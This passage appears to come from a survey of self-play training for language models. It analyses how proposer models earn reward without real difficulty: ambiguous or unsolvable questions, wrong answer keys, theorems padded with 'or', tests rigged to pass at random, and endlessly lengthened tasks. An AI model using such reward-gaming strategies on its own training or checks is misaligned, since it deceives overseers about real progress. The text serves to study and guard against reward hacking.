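The repeated puzzle was legal, had a single solution by Stockfish's estimate and took the required depth to solve. Its hundredth copy passed these tests as well as the first, because no test of a single position can detect a lack of variety. Judging realism required a comparison with human games. Neither team trained a chess player on the generated puzzles to find out whether they help with learning.

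This qualifies the argument that game rules protect training. The rules of chess excluded unanswerable questions, but the proposer still found shortcuts to its reward. Unlike a player, it didn't have to reach its positions through moves that helped it win. Models that write their own theorems in formal mathematics also produce degenerate problems that a proof checker accepts.

### The follow-up with diffusion models

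Selkee and colleagues wanted a generator that users could control. Their diffusion model starts with a blank string and fills in the squares in any order, so a user can ask for a theme such as a fork or fix some of the pieces in advance. They ran reinforcement learning twice with different rewards, which had opposite effects. In the table, the counter-intuitive share is calculated only over positions with a unique solution.

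| Model | Unique solution | Unique and on theme | Counter-intuitive | Passed both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 43.7% | 22.4% | 0.93% | 0.41% |
| Reward 10r | 38.0% | 16.4% | 2.23% | 0.85% |
| Reward 1 + 20r | 66.2% | 42.3% | 0.36% | 0.23% |

Both rewards required a unique solution, the right theme and enough variety. With a reward of 10r, a position that met these conditions received no further reward unless its solution also scored well for counter-intuitiveness. The model then produced more counter-intuitive positions but fewer with a unique solution, and the variety of its positions began to fall rapidly after about 3,000 steps.

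With a reward of 1 + 20r, a position earned a full point for meeting the conditions, however obvious the solution. The average r was still only about 0.0085 late in training, so counter-intuitiveness added about 0.17. This probably explains much of the result, though the runs also differed in other ways. In the second run, Selkee and colleagues gave the model parts of a randomly chosen best move and required it to build a position around them, which helped prevent collapse. They preferred this version because control was their main goal. The engine measured the same quantities in both runs, and the reward weights largely determined which ones improved.

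### Size as a difficulty setting

A program that generates problems can set their difficulty directly. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 such programs for training language models, covering tasks such as sorting, Sudoku, integration and finding paths through graphs. Each has a whole-number difficulty level d, starting at 0, and another program checks the answers. In the sorting task, a higher level means a longer list.

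The levels are defined so that a model that can solve every problem at one level can also solve every problem at the level below. For instance, anyone who can sort any list of eleven numbers can sort any list of ten by adding a number smaller than all the others and sorting the result. This puts the levels in order, but the steps between them may not be equally large, and some problems at a higher level may be easier than some at a lower one. For example, a list of eleven numbers that is already in order is easier to sort than a jumbled list of ten.

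Levels can also be compared only within one task, since level 5 in sorting may be easier or harder than level 5 in Sudoku. Zeng and colleagues therefore adjust the difficulty of each task to the model's results. Training starts at level 0, and a task's top level rises by one whenever the model gets at least 90% of attempts at that level right. After 400 training steps on 256 tasks at once, the top levels ranged from 0 to 12. With fixed levels, training either stalled once the model had mastered them all or wasted effort on problems that were far too hard for it.

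One of the tasks is multiplication, where a higher level means more digits. Noam Brown dismissed this kind of difficulty, and the results partly support him. A single task can supply endless problems at ever higher levels, but models did better on unfamiliar tasks when they trained on 4, 16 or 256 tasks instead of one. Training on all 400 raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points, after its original training had stopped helping much. Continuing that original training added only 0.49 points with over three times the computation. Easily adjustable difficulty was useful, but so was variety, which people had supplied by writing the tasks.

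### Rewarding the effort of an exact solver

*Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (Singla, Pareek and colleagues, 2026) measured a problem's difficulty by how much work it took a program that proves its answers. A mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, is the problem of finding the cheapest plan that satisfies a set of linear constraints when some quantities must be whole numbers. For example, a company may need to decide which depots to open and how much each should ship to each customer. Whether a depot is open is a whole number, 1 for open or 0 for closed, while a shipment can be any amount.

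An exact solver first lets the yes-or-no decisions take fractional values, such as 0.3 of a depot, which makes the problem much easier to solve. The lowest cost in this version is a lower limit on the true cost. The solver tightens this limit with extra constraints called cuts, then splits the problem into cases, such as "depot 4 is open" and "depot 4 is closed", and continues until it has proved which plan is best. Each case is a node in the search, which needs one node for an easy problem and may need thousands for a hard one.

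Singla and colleagues trained language models to write such problems and scored them with a fixed solver, SCIP. Most of the hardness score came from log N/log 5,000, where N is the number of nodes, so one node scores 0, about 71 score one half, and 5,000 or more score 1. The rest came from the gap remaining between the limit and the true cost after the cuts. The total reward also included smaller terms for the requested size and for variety, and was zero unless the problem was valid and had a finite best answer. The validity check also rejected extreme coefficients and unbounded quantities, which can increase a solver's work without making the decision harder.

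Training a model based on the open Gemma-4-12B multiplied the median number of nodes by 1.7 to 5.0 on depot problems and by 1.9 to 4.5 on a graph problem, depending on size. Problems about packing items into containers stayed easy whatever the model did. With settings chosen on the generated graph problems, the solver SCIP solved 35 of 40 auction problems from another collection within ten seconds, compared with 14 on its default settings. This is evidence that the generated problems are useful for tuning a solver, but not that they are useful for training a language model.

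### Hard for which solver?

In an earlier version of the same experiment, the model learned to exploit one solver's weakness. This version used the solver HiGHS and measured the gap before any cuts. The model learned to link each depot's open-or-closed decision to its total shipments through a single loose constraint. In the fractional version, a depot could then ship goods while almost entirely closed, at almost no cost. HiGHS could solve at most 6% of these problems without splitting them into cases. SCIP and a commercial solver, Gurobi, solved between a third and over half of them that way, because their cuts tightened the loose constraint. The model had learned to write easy problems in an awkward form, much as a proposer might lower the solve rate by wording an easy question badly.

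Singla and colleagues then measured difficulty after the cuts instead, and checked the new problems with all three solvers. The trained model's problems needed the most nodes in every comparison except the smallest depot problems under Gurobi, where the typical problem from every model needed no splitting. This is good evidence that the difficulty was not specific to SCIP. However, all three solvers use cuts and case-splitting, so their agreement is weaker evidence of how hard the problems would be for a person or a language model.

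Chess engines and people solve puzzles very differently. An engine can examine thousands of positions that a person would never consider, while a person may recognise a familiar pattern at once. On about 36,000 Lichess puzzles, Feng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 between their counter-intuitiveness score and the human rating, so each accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other. The score's correlation with a puzzle's popularity was close to zero.

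A chess engine may still hold information about human judgements that its moves and evaluations leave out. Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, trained one language model on these outputs as text, and gave a second model both the text and direct access to the engine's internal activations. Only the second model learned to estimate how interesting people would find a puzzle.

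The effort an algorithm spends on a position is evidence of how hard that position is for similar algorithms, and weaker evidence for other solvers. In self-play, the most important solver is the model being trained, and its solve rate directly measures how hard a problem is for it. But Singla and colleagues point out that this measure shifts as the model learns, so a problem with a solve rate of 0.25 early in training may be very different from one with the same rate later. A fixed solver keeps the scale constant, but the problems it finds hard may not be hard for the model.

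## How a proposer of language problems earns reward without real difficulty

In most proposer-solver systems, the proposer's reward depends on the solve rate s, which drops when a question is senseless as well as when it is hard. A proposer that writes in ordinary language can therefore increase its reward without asking anything difficult.

### What the reward formulas favour

Researchers commonly use one of three formulas for the proposer's reward. *CompassPlay* describes 1 − s as a common choice, with no reward if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. The other two are s(1 − s) and 1 − 2∣s − 0.5∣. The table gives the values of all three for eight attempts at one problem.

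| Correct attempts | s | 1 − s | s(1 − s) | 1 − 2∣s − 0.5∣ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.109 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.109 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The proposer earns the most reward under 1 − s when the solver succeeds exactly once, and under the other two formulas when the solver succeeds half the time.

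The formula s(1 − s) reflects how the solver learns. After the training step subtracts the average reward s, a correct attempt has 1 − s and a failed one has −s. The average square of these numbers is s(1 − s)² + (1 − s)s², which simplifies to s(1 − s). It is largest when half of the attempts succeed. When all attempts have the same result, it is zero and the solver learns nothing.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) rewards the proposer with 1 − 2∣s − 0.5∣, where s is the solver's success rate, and justifies this with a related result. The distance between the current solver and the best possible one, measured as a KL divergence, is at least s(1 − s)/2β², where β is a training constant. A problem with s = 0.5 therefore guarantees the most room for improvement. However, the "best possible" solver is the one that earns the highest reward. If the verifier marks wrong answers as correct,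 the formula measures how far the solver is from giving those wrong answers every time.

Changing the reward formula has not brought clear gains. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tried R-Zero's formula, 1 − 2∣s − 0.5∣, in Absolute Zero, where one model writes and solves Python tasks and the proposer's reward is normally 1 − s. Final validation accuracy fell by 2%, and they concluded that R-Zero's gains must come from its other parts. In *Learnable Curricula via Self-Play for Verifiable Reasoning Tasks*, Wen used s(1 − s) to train a proposer that only chose the difficulty of Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. This proposer wrote no text, so it could not confuse the solver with its wording, but its curriculum still did worse than fixed, uniform and hand-scheduled ones. Wen traced the failure to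 a loss of variety in what the proposer chose.

*CompassPlay* points out that two problems with the same solve rate also earn the same reward, even if one teaches the solver far more than the other. The rest of this section covers invalid problems and leaves valid but useless ones to the next.

### An ambiguous question that earns full reward

A proposer might ask, "What is half of eight plus six?" The answer is 10 if the solver halves the eight and then adds six, and 7 if it adds first. Both readings are defensible, and a young child could do the arithmetic for either. A solver that chooses each reading half the time and makes no arithmetic mistakes might answer 10 five times and 7 five times in ten attempts. Whichever answer the verifier accepts, s is then 0.5. The proposer earns 1 under 1 − 2∣s − 0.5∣ and 0.25 under s(1 − s), the maximum reward under each formula.

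The split will usually be a little uneven by chance. If the verifier accepts the more common answer, as in R-Zero, the reward averages about 0.75 over all possible splits of ten attempts. The average reward is also about 0.75 for a hard, clearly worded problem that the solver gets right half the time, making a different mistake whenever it fails.

The reward formula 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate, gives only 0.5 for a question with two equally likely readings, but the proposer can earn more by adding readings. If a question has five equally likely readings and the proposer records one as correct, the solver will typically match it in two of ten attempts, for a reward of 0.8.

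If the proposer worded the question clearly, as "Halve eight, then add six", the solver would succeed every time and the reward would be zero under all three formulas. Training therefore discourages clear wording for easy questions.

### Other routes to unearned reward

Ambiguity is one of several ways to lower the solve rate without making a problem harder.

| Route | Example | Effect on the solver |
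|---|---|---|
| Missing information | "A shop takes 20% off a shirt. What does it cost now?" | It has to guess the original price, and some guesses coincide |
| Ambiguity | "What is half of eight plus six?" | Its answers split between the readings |
| Wrong reference answer | 17 × 24, with 418 recorded instead of 408 | It succeeds only by making the same mistake |
| Unsolvable task | A program must pass two tests that have the same input but different outputs | Every program fails at least one test |
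| Trivial question mislabelled by majority vote | 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, when most attempts drop the fraction | The exact answer counts as wrong |

Chen and colleagues' *Self-Questioning Language Models* presents the last example, which comes from its training, as evidence that the proposer was learning to write more challenging arithmetic. Since 384 ÷ 104 is about 3.69, the correct answer is about 235.69. The solver worked out the 3.69, kept only the 3 and answered 235. If most attempts do the same, a majority vote marks 235 as correct, and training teaches the solver to drop fractions.

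The proposer can earn Chen and colleagues' reward for programming problems by writing an unsolvable one. It writes a problem with five tests and earns 1 if the solver's program passes some of them but not all. If one test is wrong, a correct program passes the other four and the proposer receives its full reward. Such a problem never becomes too easy, however good the solver gets. This follows from the reward formula, and Chen and colleagues don't report how often it happened.

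*Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) describes an attempt to block some of these routes. In its system, the proposer writes both the question and its answer, and the paper identifies questions with incorrect answers as reward hacking. The proposer earns nothing when the solve rate is at or below a threshold. A question that the solver always answers correctly still earns 0.1, so that it is worth more than an unsolvable one. The threshold catches most wrong reference answers, but it also removes the hardest valid problems, and a question that splits the solver's answers evenly passes easily.

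*Search Self-play* (2025) warns that adversarial training can lose its effect through reward hacking unless the proposed questions are correct, so it checks them against retrieved documents. According to *SPADE*, a purely adversarial designer of training environments is free to make them unsolvable. *SPADE* rewards its own designer partly for hints that help the solver, but 60% of the reward's weight is on the solver's win rate, which earns the full score between 0.4 and 0.6.

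### Why agreement cannot separate confusion from difficulty

A majority vote gives an answer key without a calculator or a human expert. The solver answers the same question several times, the most common answer counts as correct, and s becomes the share of attempts that agree with it. This is plausible because a sum has many wrong answers but only one right one, so correct attempts should tend to agree.

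A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10, because the puzzle takes some thought even though its wording is clear. A solver that makes this mistake half the time gives five answers of 5 and five of 10 in ten attempts. The question "What is half of eight plus six?" produces the same even split, between 7 and 10, because its wording is ambiguous, although either reading takes almost no thought.

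Any score that depends only on how often each answer appears must be the same for both. Taking a thousand samples instead of ten would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't explain it. Explaining it requires something else, such as a worked solution or a reader who notices the two meanings.

High agreement has a similar weakness. It can mean that a question is easy and the solver is right, or that the solver makes the same mistake on every attempt, as with the dropped fraction. Chen and colleagues write that if the model keeps arriving at the same wrong answer, nothing in the system can correct it without outside guidance.

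### R-Zero

Huang and colleagues start with two copies of one base model, a Challenger (the proposer) and a Solver. They prompt the Challenger to write a competition-style mathematics problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The Solver answers each question ten times, and the Challenger earns 1 − 2∣s − 0.5∣, where s is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. A penalty reduces the reward for questions that closely resemble others in the same batch. Each question must also appear between the right tags, but nothing checks whether it makes sense.

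After a few training steps, the Challenger writes 8,000 questions. Questions on which three to seven of the ten answers agree become the Solver's training data, with the most common answer treated as correct. The two then repeat the cycle.

The researchers argue that this filter also removes bad questions, since very low agreement among the solver's answers often means that a question is ambiguous or badly posed. This works when the answers scatter widely, but a question with two equally likely readings would pass about 89% of the time. Even so, removing the filter lowered the average score on general reasoning tests from 31.15 to 26.69, although it also let in questions that were too easy.

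Huang and colleagues checked the answer keys against answers from two stronger models, GPT-4o and a Gemini model. The table shows the results for a four-billion-parameter model and the model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Iteration | Mathematics score | Keys correct according to GPT-4o | Keys correct according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.58 | | |
| 1 | 48.06 | 79% | 71.0% |
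| 2 | 48.44 | 69% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.07 | 63% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.52 | | 42.2% |

Most of the improvement came in the first iteration, and the score fell in the fourth. By then, well over half the keys were wrong, according to Gemini. Smaller models peaked earlier, and the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one iteration.

The smallest model began to decline when 70.6% of its keys were correct, while the larger one was still improving at 48.8%. Huang and colleagues conclude that wrong keys aren't the only cause of the decline, and suggest that models trained only on their own output lose variety or amplify their own biases.

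They also report that the questions became harder. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, the Solver from the first iteration got 59% of that iteration's questions right, but only 47% of the third iteration's. Harder questions would produce this drop, but so would more ambiguous ones, because GPT-4o and the Solver would sometimes answer different readings of the same question. The fall in key accuracy has the same two explanations. The researchers treated GPT-4o as a perfect annotator, but a question with no definite answer can't have a correct key.

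R-Zero's gains still count against the strongest version of the argument about rules, because they show that a proposer with a flawed reward can be useful for a while. Training the Challenger made a difference, since questions from an untrained one raised the mathematics score only to about 45.

The decline may also depend on the design. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) compared their system with R-Zero and *G-Zero* (2026), which also start without data. They found that those two got worse after two iterations, while their own system kept improving through at least ten, even though its Challenger earns more when the Solver scores badly. They attribute this mainly to training the judge that scores the answers alongside the Challenger and Solver. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, a position paper, argues more generally that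 such loops plateau early because they often produce more data without giving the model more to learn.

### Self-Questioning Language Models

Chen and colleagues use a simpler reward. The solver answers each arithmetic or algebra question four times, and the proposer earns 1 if two or three of the answers agree, and 0 if all four agree or all four differ. A question with two equally likely readings earns the reward seven times out of eight. The researchers say they have no safeguard to ensure the questions are reasonable or relevant.

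Their three-billion-parameter models still improved on problems with known answers. The table compares the full method with one version that rewarded the solver only for formatting its answer correctly and another that never trained the proposer.

| Training | Three-digit multiplication | Linear equations | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.791 | 0.440 | 0.320 |
| Reward for format only | 0.826 | 0.553 | |
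| Proposer never trained | 0.934 | 0.563 | 0.343 |
| Full method | 0.948 | 0.600 | 0.391 |

About 70% of the gain on linear equations may come from learning the answer format. Format explains much less of the gain on multiplication, but there an untrained proposer did nearly as well as a trained one. An untrained proposer can't learn to exploit its reward, so if most of the gain is possible without training the proposer, these experiments are a weak test of how the reward affects a proposer in the long run.

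The results also provide little evidence about stability. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the majority vote was right. Their scores average the best result that each of three runs reached within 100 training steps, which would hide any later decline.

### Training with and without a gate

R-Zero and *Self-Questioning Language Models* change too many things at once to show what causes a collapse. *Survive or Collapse* reports a more controlled experiment on the first section's task, predicting a Python program's output. The researchers used one four-billion-parameter model in both roles and varied which problems entered the training data and the reward for each role.

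The gate ran each program twice and admitted it only if both runs finished and gave the same output. With the gate off, the system admitted every proposal it could parse.

Under one reward scheme, each of the solver's 16 attempts earned 1 if it matched the interpreter's output. Under the other, each attempt earned the share of the 16 that gave the same answer. If 12 agreed, each of those 12 earned 0.75, whether or not their answer was right.

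The proposer always earned 1 − s. The researchers calculated s using either the interpreter's output or the output the proposer claimed its program would give.

They ran seven of the eight combinations on Python, then repeated them in a small language made for the experiment, with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. An expression in this language has exactly one value for any given x and y. For example, ADD(x, MAX(x, y)) is 8 when x is 3 and y is 5. The output of a Python program can vary between runs, such as in the order in which it prints a set of words. The table shows accuracy on test problems after training.

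| Proposer's s based on | Solver rewarded for | Gate | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Its own claim | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
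| Its own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

On Python, every run with the gate learned, even when the solver never received a true answer. Without the gate, the model always ended up far worse than the untrained one and could hardly predict any program's output. It also got worse at two tasks outside the training data, predicting a program's input and writing code.

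According to the researchers, the collapse happened in two ways, one of which came from rewarding the solver when its attempts agreed. The easiest way to earn that reward was to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. Within about 200 steps, the solver's reward was close to 1 and its accuracy was close to 0. Once all the attempts agree, their rewards are equal, so training can no longer move the solver away from the wrong answer.

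When the reward was for the true output, the flaw was in the proposer's programs, whose output depended on the order of a set, the display of a decimal number or some side effect. The solver couldn't have predicted that output by reasoning about the code. Like the ambiguous phrase "half of eight plus six", these programs had several possible results, and the solver failed to guess which one the interpreter had recorded. The low solve rate then earned the proposer a high reward.

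Turning the gate off also admitted programs that crashed, so the Python runs alone don't prove that ambiguity was the cause. The small language is a useful comparison because its expressions could still fail, for instance by dividing by zero, but could not have two values. Without the gate, solvers rewarded for true outputs scored 0.50 and 0.58, close to the 0.53 they started with. Each score comes from 150 test problems, with a standard error of about 0.04, so neither clearly differs from the starting score.

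This is the best experimental support so far for the argument about rules. An environment that cannot produce ambiguity needs no separate filter for it, at least when the solver is rewarded for true outputs. A game engine meets both conditions because each finished game has exactly one result, which determines the reward.

Both conditions seem to matter, since solvers rewarded for agreement fell to 0.38 and 0.18 in the same unambiguous language. The two solvers that avoided collapse without a gate did not clearly improve.

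Neither task was a game, so the experiment did not test whether opponents in a game provide useful difficulty. The tasks were not in free natural language either. A Python program is ambiguous only in a few technical ways, and running it twice reveals many of them. English is far more ambiguous and has no interpreter, so word problems may well produce the collapse at least as easily, and a gate for them would be much harder to build.

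### The grounded-proposer paradox

*Survive or Collapse* reports Python runs that had no gate and rewarded the solver for agreement. In these runs, the solver collapsed in fewer steps when the interpreter's output determined the proposer's reward than when the proposer's own claim did. The researchers call this the grounded-proposer paradox, because one might expect a proposer that is "grounded", or tied to true outputs, to make training more stable.

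They suggest that a grounded proposer writes cleaner, better structured programs, so the solver's attempts agree more quickly. Since the solver's reward doesn't favour the right answer, the attempts can settle on a wrong one, and better problems make this happen sooner. With the gate on, the same pair of rewards gave a score of 0.67, so a grounded proposer was harmful only without the gate.

The evidence for the paradox is weaker than the evidence for the gate. Both runs ended near zero, so the evidence concerns how fast they collapsed, and the researchers report no spread across repeated runs. In the small language, the run with the grounded proposer ended higher, at 0.38 against 0.18. The Python runs do show that checking the proposer's answers won't protect a solver that earns its reward for agreeing with itself.

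### How much a gate may leak

A gate is unlikely to keep out every bad problem in ordinary language, so it matters how many a system can tolerate. In an experiment on this question with Python programs, each program that failed the gate was still admitted with probability ε, the leak rate. The solver was rewarded for agreement, and the proposer's reward depended on its own claims, so neither reward used the programs' true outputs.

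Accuracy on the training task was 0.674 with no leak, 0.668 at a leak rate of 0.05, and 0.651 at 0.20, but it fell to 0.004 at 0.40. The problem was visible in the training data at a much lower leak rate, since the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44 at a leak rate of only 0.05. A broader test that included other tasks was slower to reveal it, and at a leak rate of 0.40 the score on that test was still slightly above the starting level, even though accuracy on the training task had collapsed.

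A known theorem about learning from noisy verifiers wouldn't have predicted this. It applies to fixed sets of problems, where a model can keep learning as long as the verifier accepts good problems more often than bad ones, which is true here at every leak rate below 1. The researchers think self-play is more fragile because the bad problems that are accepted also change what the proposer writes next. The leak rate is also the chance that a single failed program is accepted, so a proposer that writes mostly failed programs can fill the training data with them even when the leak rate is fairly low.

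In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then had a leak rate of 0.05. Accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a run that stayed strict and 0.668 for a run that had the same leak from the beginning. It is unclear why a small leak would do so much more damage when it starts later. Chance variation between runs may be part of the explanation, so the exact thresholds are less reliable than the overall pattern.

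Under the strict gate, learning was fast for about 160 steps while the proposer supplied new problems, slowed while the solver reused old ones, and stopped at about step 440. By the end, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs entered the training data. The researchers attribute this low share mainly to the requirement that problems match the solver's level. A higher leak rate increased the supply only in runs where the solver had already collapsed.

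## Why a correct answer check does not certify useful difficulty

The failures in the last section came from questions without a definite answer or from rewards for wrong answers. A proof checker or an interpreter can prevent both. But checkable answers alone do not make self-play safe, because a proposer can still write problems that are valid, solvable, correctly marked and hard, yet teach the solver nothing worth knowing. Even a perfect verifier would not reject these problems, because it checks only whether an answer is right.

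### Theorems padded with "or"

Lean is a computer language for writing mathematics. A theorem in Lean has one exact meaning, and the Lean compiler accepts a proof only if every step follows. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to study what a proposer does over a long training run. They wanted a seven-billion-parameter model to prove as many as possible of 3,323 fixed target theorems, ranging from school to undergraduate level. A model learns nothing from a theorem it never proves, so in their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, the model also writes easier theorems as stepping stones.

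Three copies of the model act as a Conjecturer (the proposer), a Solver and a judge called the Guide. Each round has four steps:

1. For every target that the Solver has not yet proved, the Conjecturer reads the target and writes one related but simpler theorem.
2. The Solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The Solver trains on its correct proofs of theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts.
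4. The Guide scores the new theorems, and the Conjecturer trains on a reward that multiplies this score by a measure of difficulty.

The difficulty measure is 1 − s, or zero if every attempt fails or the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. The Guide rates a theorem's relevance to its target from 0 to 5 and the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and sets redundancy to 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises and 0 otherwise. Its score is

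max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)),

but any theorem with a complexity of 3 or 4 scores zero. A theorem with a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundant premises scores 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 out of a possible 8. If the Conjecturer adds two or three unrelated alternatives joined by "or", the complexity rises to at least 3 and the score falls to zero.

Adding alternatives to a theorem with "or" is an easy way to make it harder to prove. Take the statement that, for every whole number n, "n² + n is even, or n² + 1 is divisible by 7, or n is a perfect cube". The first part is always true and easy to prove, and proving it proves the whole statement. A solver that starts on one of the other parts will probably fail. Adding more false leads lowers the solve rate further, although the proof needs the same mathematics.

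When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the share of new theorems with an "or" in the conclusion rose above 80% and later came close to 100%, compared with less than 10% among the targets. The average conclusion also grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the targets. For one target about side lengths, the full system wrote a related theorem that assumed an order for the sides, which a proof by cases needs. The version without the Guide wrote a convoluted set of alternatives. Still, every theorem that earned a reward had at least one proof that Lean accepted.

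### How much the judge helped

To compare long runs, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of targets proved after C attempts:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B).

Here R₀ is the starting share, M and B describe how quickly the curve rises, and A is the asymptotic solve rate, the share that the curve approaches with unlimited training. A was 7% higher for the full system than for the best ordinary reinforcement learning. The full system also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved, although it had about twice as many attempts.

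Most of this gain did not depend on the Guide. The asymptotic solve rate was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it, and refitting the curve to random halves of the data changed the estimated asymptote by about 1.1%. The system with the Guide was ahead throughout training, so the Guide probably helped, but the collapse in the Conjecturer's output harmed the Solver's learning much less than one might expect.

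A likely reason is that the Conjecturer could still read the unsolved targets. In another run, Bailey and colleagues removed both the targets and the Guide, and rewarded the Conjecturer only for difficulty. It wrote many theorems that were hard but provable, and the Solver trained on them, yet the Solver proved no more targets than with ordinary reinforcement learning. A proof checker and a solve rate can certify that such theorems are provable and hard, but not that training on them will help with the targets. The theorems may have taught the Solver something else, but the researchers measured only progress on the targets.

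A Conjecturer that read the targets but was never trained did better than ordinary reinforcement learning but worse than both trained versions that read them. The Solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem this Conjecturer wrote. Rewarding difficulty therefore helped somewhat, as long as something else tied the new theorems to a goal.

The Guide also depended on people. During a long trial run, the researchers read the generated theorems, looked for flaws and told the Guide to penalize them. The resulting instructions give a score of zero to the same kind of conclusion that became dominant without the Guide. The experiment shows that a language model can enforce a standard that people have described to it, but not that it would notice a new form of padding. The researchers expect that a fixed Guide will not be enough for the hardest problems.

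Lean checks a whole proof, but many other verifiers check only the final answer, so a model can pass with bad reasoning. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) examines problems that a model sometimes answers correctly but doesn't learn from. The reasoning behind the correct answers was much worse on these problems than on ones the model could learn, and on many of them it stayed poor throughout training. A solve rate above zero therefore doesn't guarantee that the solver has any sound reasoning to learn from.

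### The challenger's best solve rate

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* explains why a proposer might settle on useless problems. In the paper, a challenger plants software bugs for a solver to repair. The challenger earns −1 if its bug fails a set of consistency checks. If the bug passes, the challenger earns −α when the solver always or never repairs it, and otherwise 1 − (1 + α)s, where s is the fraction of attempts in which the solver repairs the bug and α is 0.8.

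This formula seems to favour the smallest possible solve rate above zero. However, the system has to estimate s from a limited number of attempts G, usually eight. If a bug's true solve rate p is 0.01, all eight attempts will probably fail and the challenger will lose 0.8. The average reward over all possible outcomes works out as

R(p) = 1 − (1 + α)[p + (1 − p)^G],

where (1 − p)^G is the chance that every attempt fails. The average is highest when (1 − p)^(G−1) = 1/G. For eight attempts this gives p ≈ 0.26, in line with the paper's figure of around 0.2. The value of α makes no difference to the best p, but the number of attempts does. With 64 attempts, the best p falls to about 0.06.

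The challenger's ideal solve rate thus depends on how many attempts the researchers have the compute to run, not on what the solver most needs to learn. A challenger that holds the solve rate at this level earns the highest average reward even if the solver never improves.

### Making success random

One way to hold the solve rate steady is to write a test that passes at random with probability p. Designers can try to prevent this, but the paper's appendix describes a way round each fix:

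- The designers require a test to give the same verdict each time it runs on the same code. The challenger computes a random-looking number from the text of the code. Each repair then always gets the same verdict, but different repairs pass or fail as if by the toss of a coin.
- The designers also require the original, working code to pass. The challenger adds an exception for that exact text.
- The designers fix the tests in advance. The challenger puts the random failure into the program itself and scrambles the rest of the code so that the solver can't find it.

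The solver can do nothing to raise its chances, so training reinforces whatever the lucky attempts happened to contain.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) runs each proposed Python program repeatedly to guard against random outcomes, as the gate in *Survive or Collapse* did. This rejects a simple coin toss, but it may accept a program that does a long, pointless calculation and returns the remainder after dividing the result by four. The output is the same on every run, and the interpreter computes it immediately. A solver that can't follow the calculation and guesses at random will still be right about a quarter of the time, so under the common reward of 1 − s, the program gets about 0.75.

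### The tunnel-vision challenger

In the appendix's other strategy, a "tunnel-vision" challenger finds one setting that controls difficulty and keeps adjusting it. This requires no control over the tests and no randomness. In long multiplication, for example, the challenger adds digits until the solver succeeds at the ideal rate, then adds more when the solver improves. The solver learns something at first but eventually stops improving, because it can't learn to multiply numbers of unlimited length. The challenger still earns its highest reward. This is how a system could arrive at the 30-digit multiplication that Noam Brown warned about.

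A challenger can turn almost any collection of moderately hard tasks into such a setting by chaining them and requiring the solver to get them all right. If the solver succeeds at each task 80% of the time and the tasks are independent, a chain of six has a solve rate of 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26. When the solver reaches 90% per task, the challenger needs a chain of 13 to get about the same solve rate. In software, the challenger could hide the same type of bug under increasingly confusing code.

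Tunnel vision seems more likely in practice than a random test, which takes deliberate design. A proposer that writes problems of various lengths and gets a higher reward for the long ones will learn to write longer problems without learning what makes a problem hard for the solver.

### Why solve-rate feedback barely helped

The researchers' own system improved while avoiding both traps. After 150 training steps, a 32-billion-parameter model had gained 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two sets of real software problems. The results were almost as good when the researchers replaced the challenger's solve-rate reward with a simpler one, 1 if the bug passed the consistency checks and −1 if it didn't, so the solve rate contributed little to the gains.

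They suggest that the challenger learns too little about what makes a bug hard from one noisy number. The formula above supports this, since bugs with true solve rates of 0.20, 0.26 and 0.35 earn average rewards of 0.34, 0.37 and 0.31, so the challenger gains little by targeting a solve rate precisely. But the reward for a single bug can range from −0.8, if all eight attempts fail, to 0.775, if exactly one succeeds. Bailey and colleagues found that the signal can also vanish. With a different training method, their Solver lost nearly all variety and either always or never proved a given theorem, which left the Conjecturer with no reward to learn from.

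The instructions to the challenger made a clearer difference. When the researchers only asked for bugs, the model made trivial changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. It wrote better training problems when told to remove large pieces of code, and the best ones when some prompts asked it to undo changes from the project's history. Real software and human instructions thus supplied much of the useful difficulty that the reward could not.

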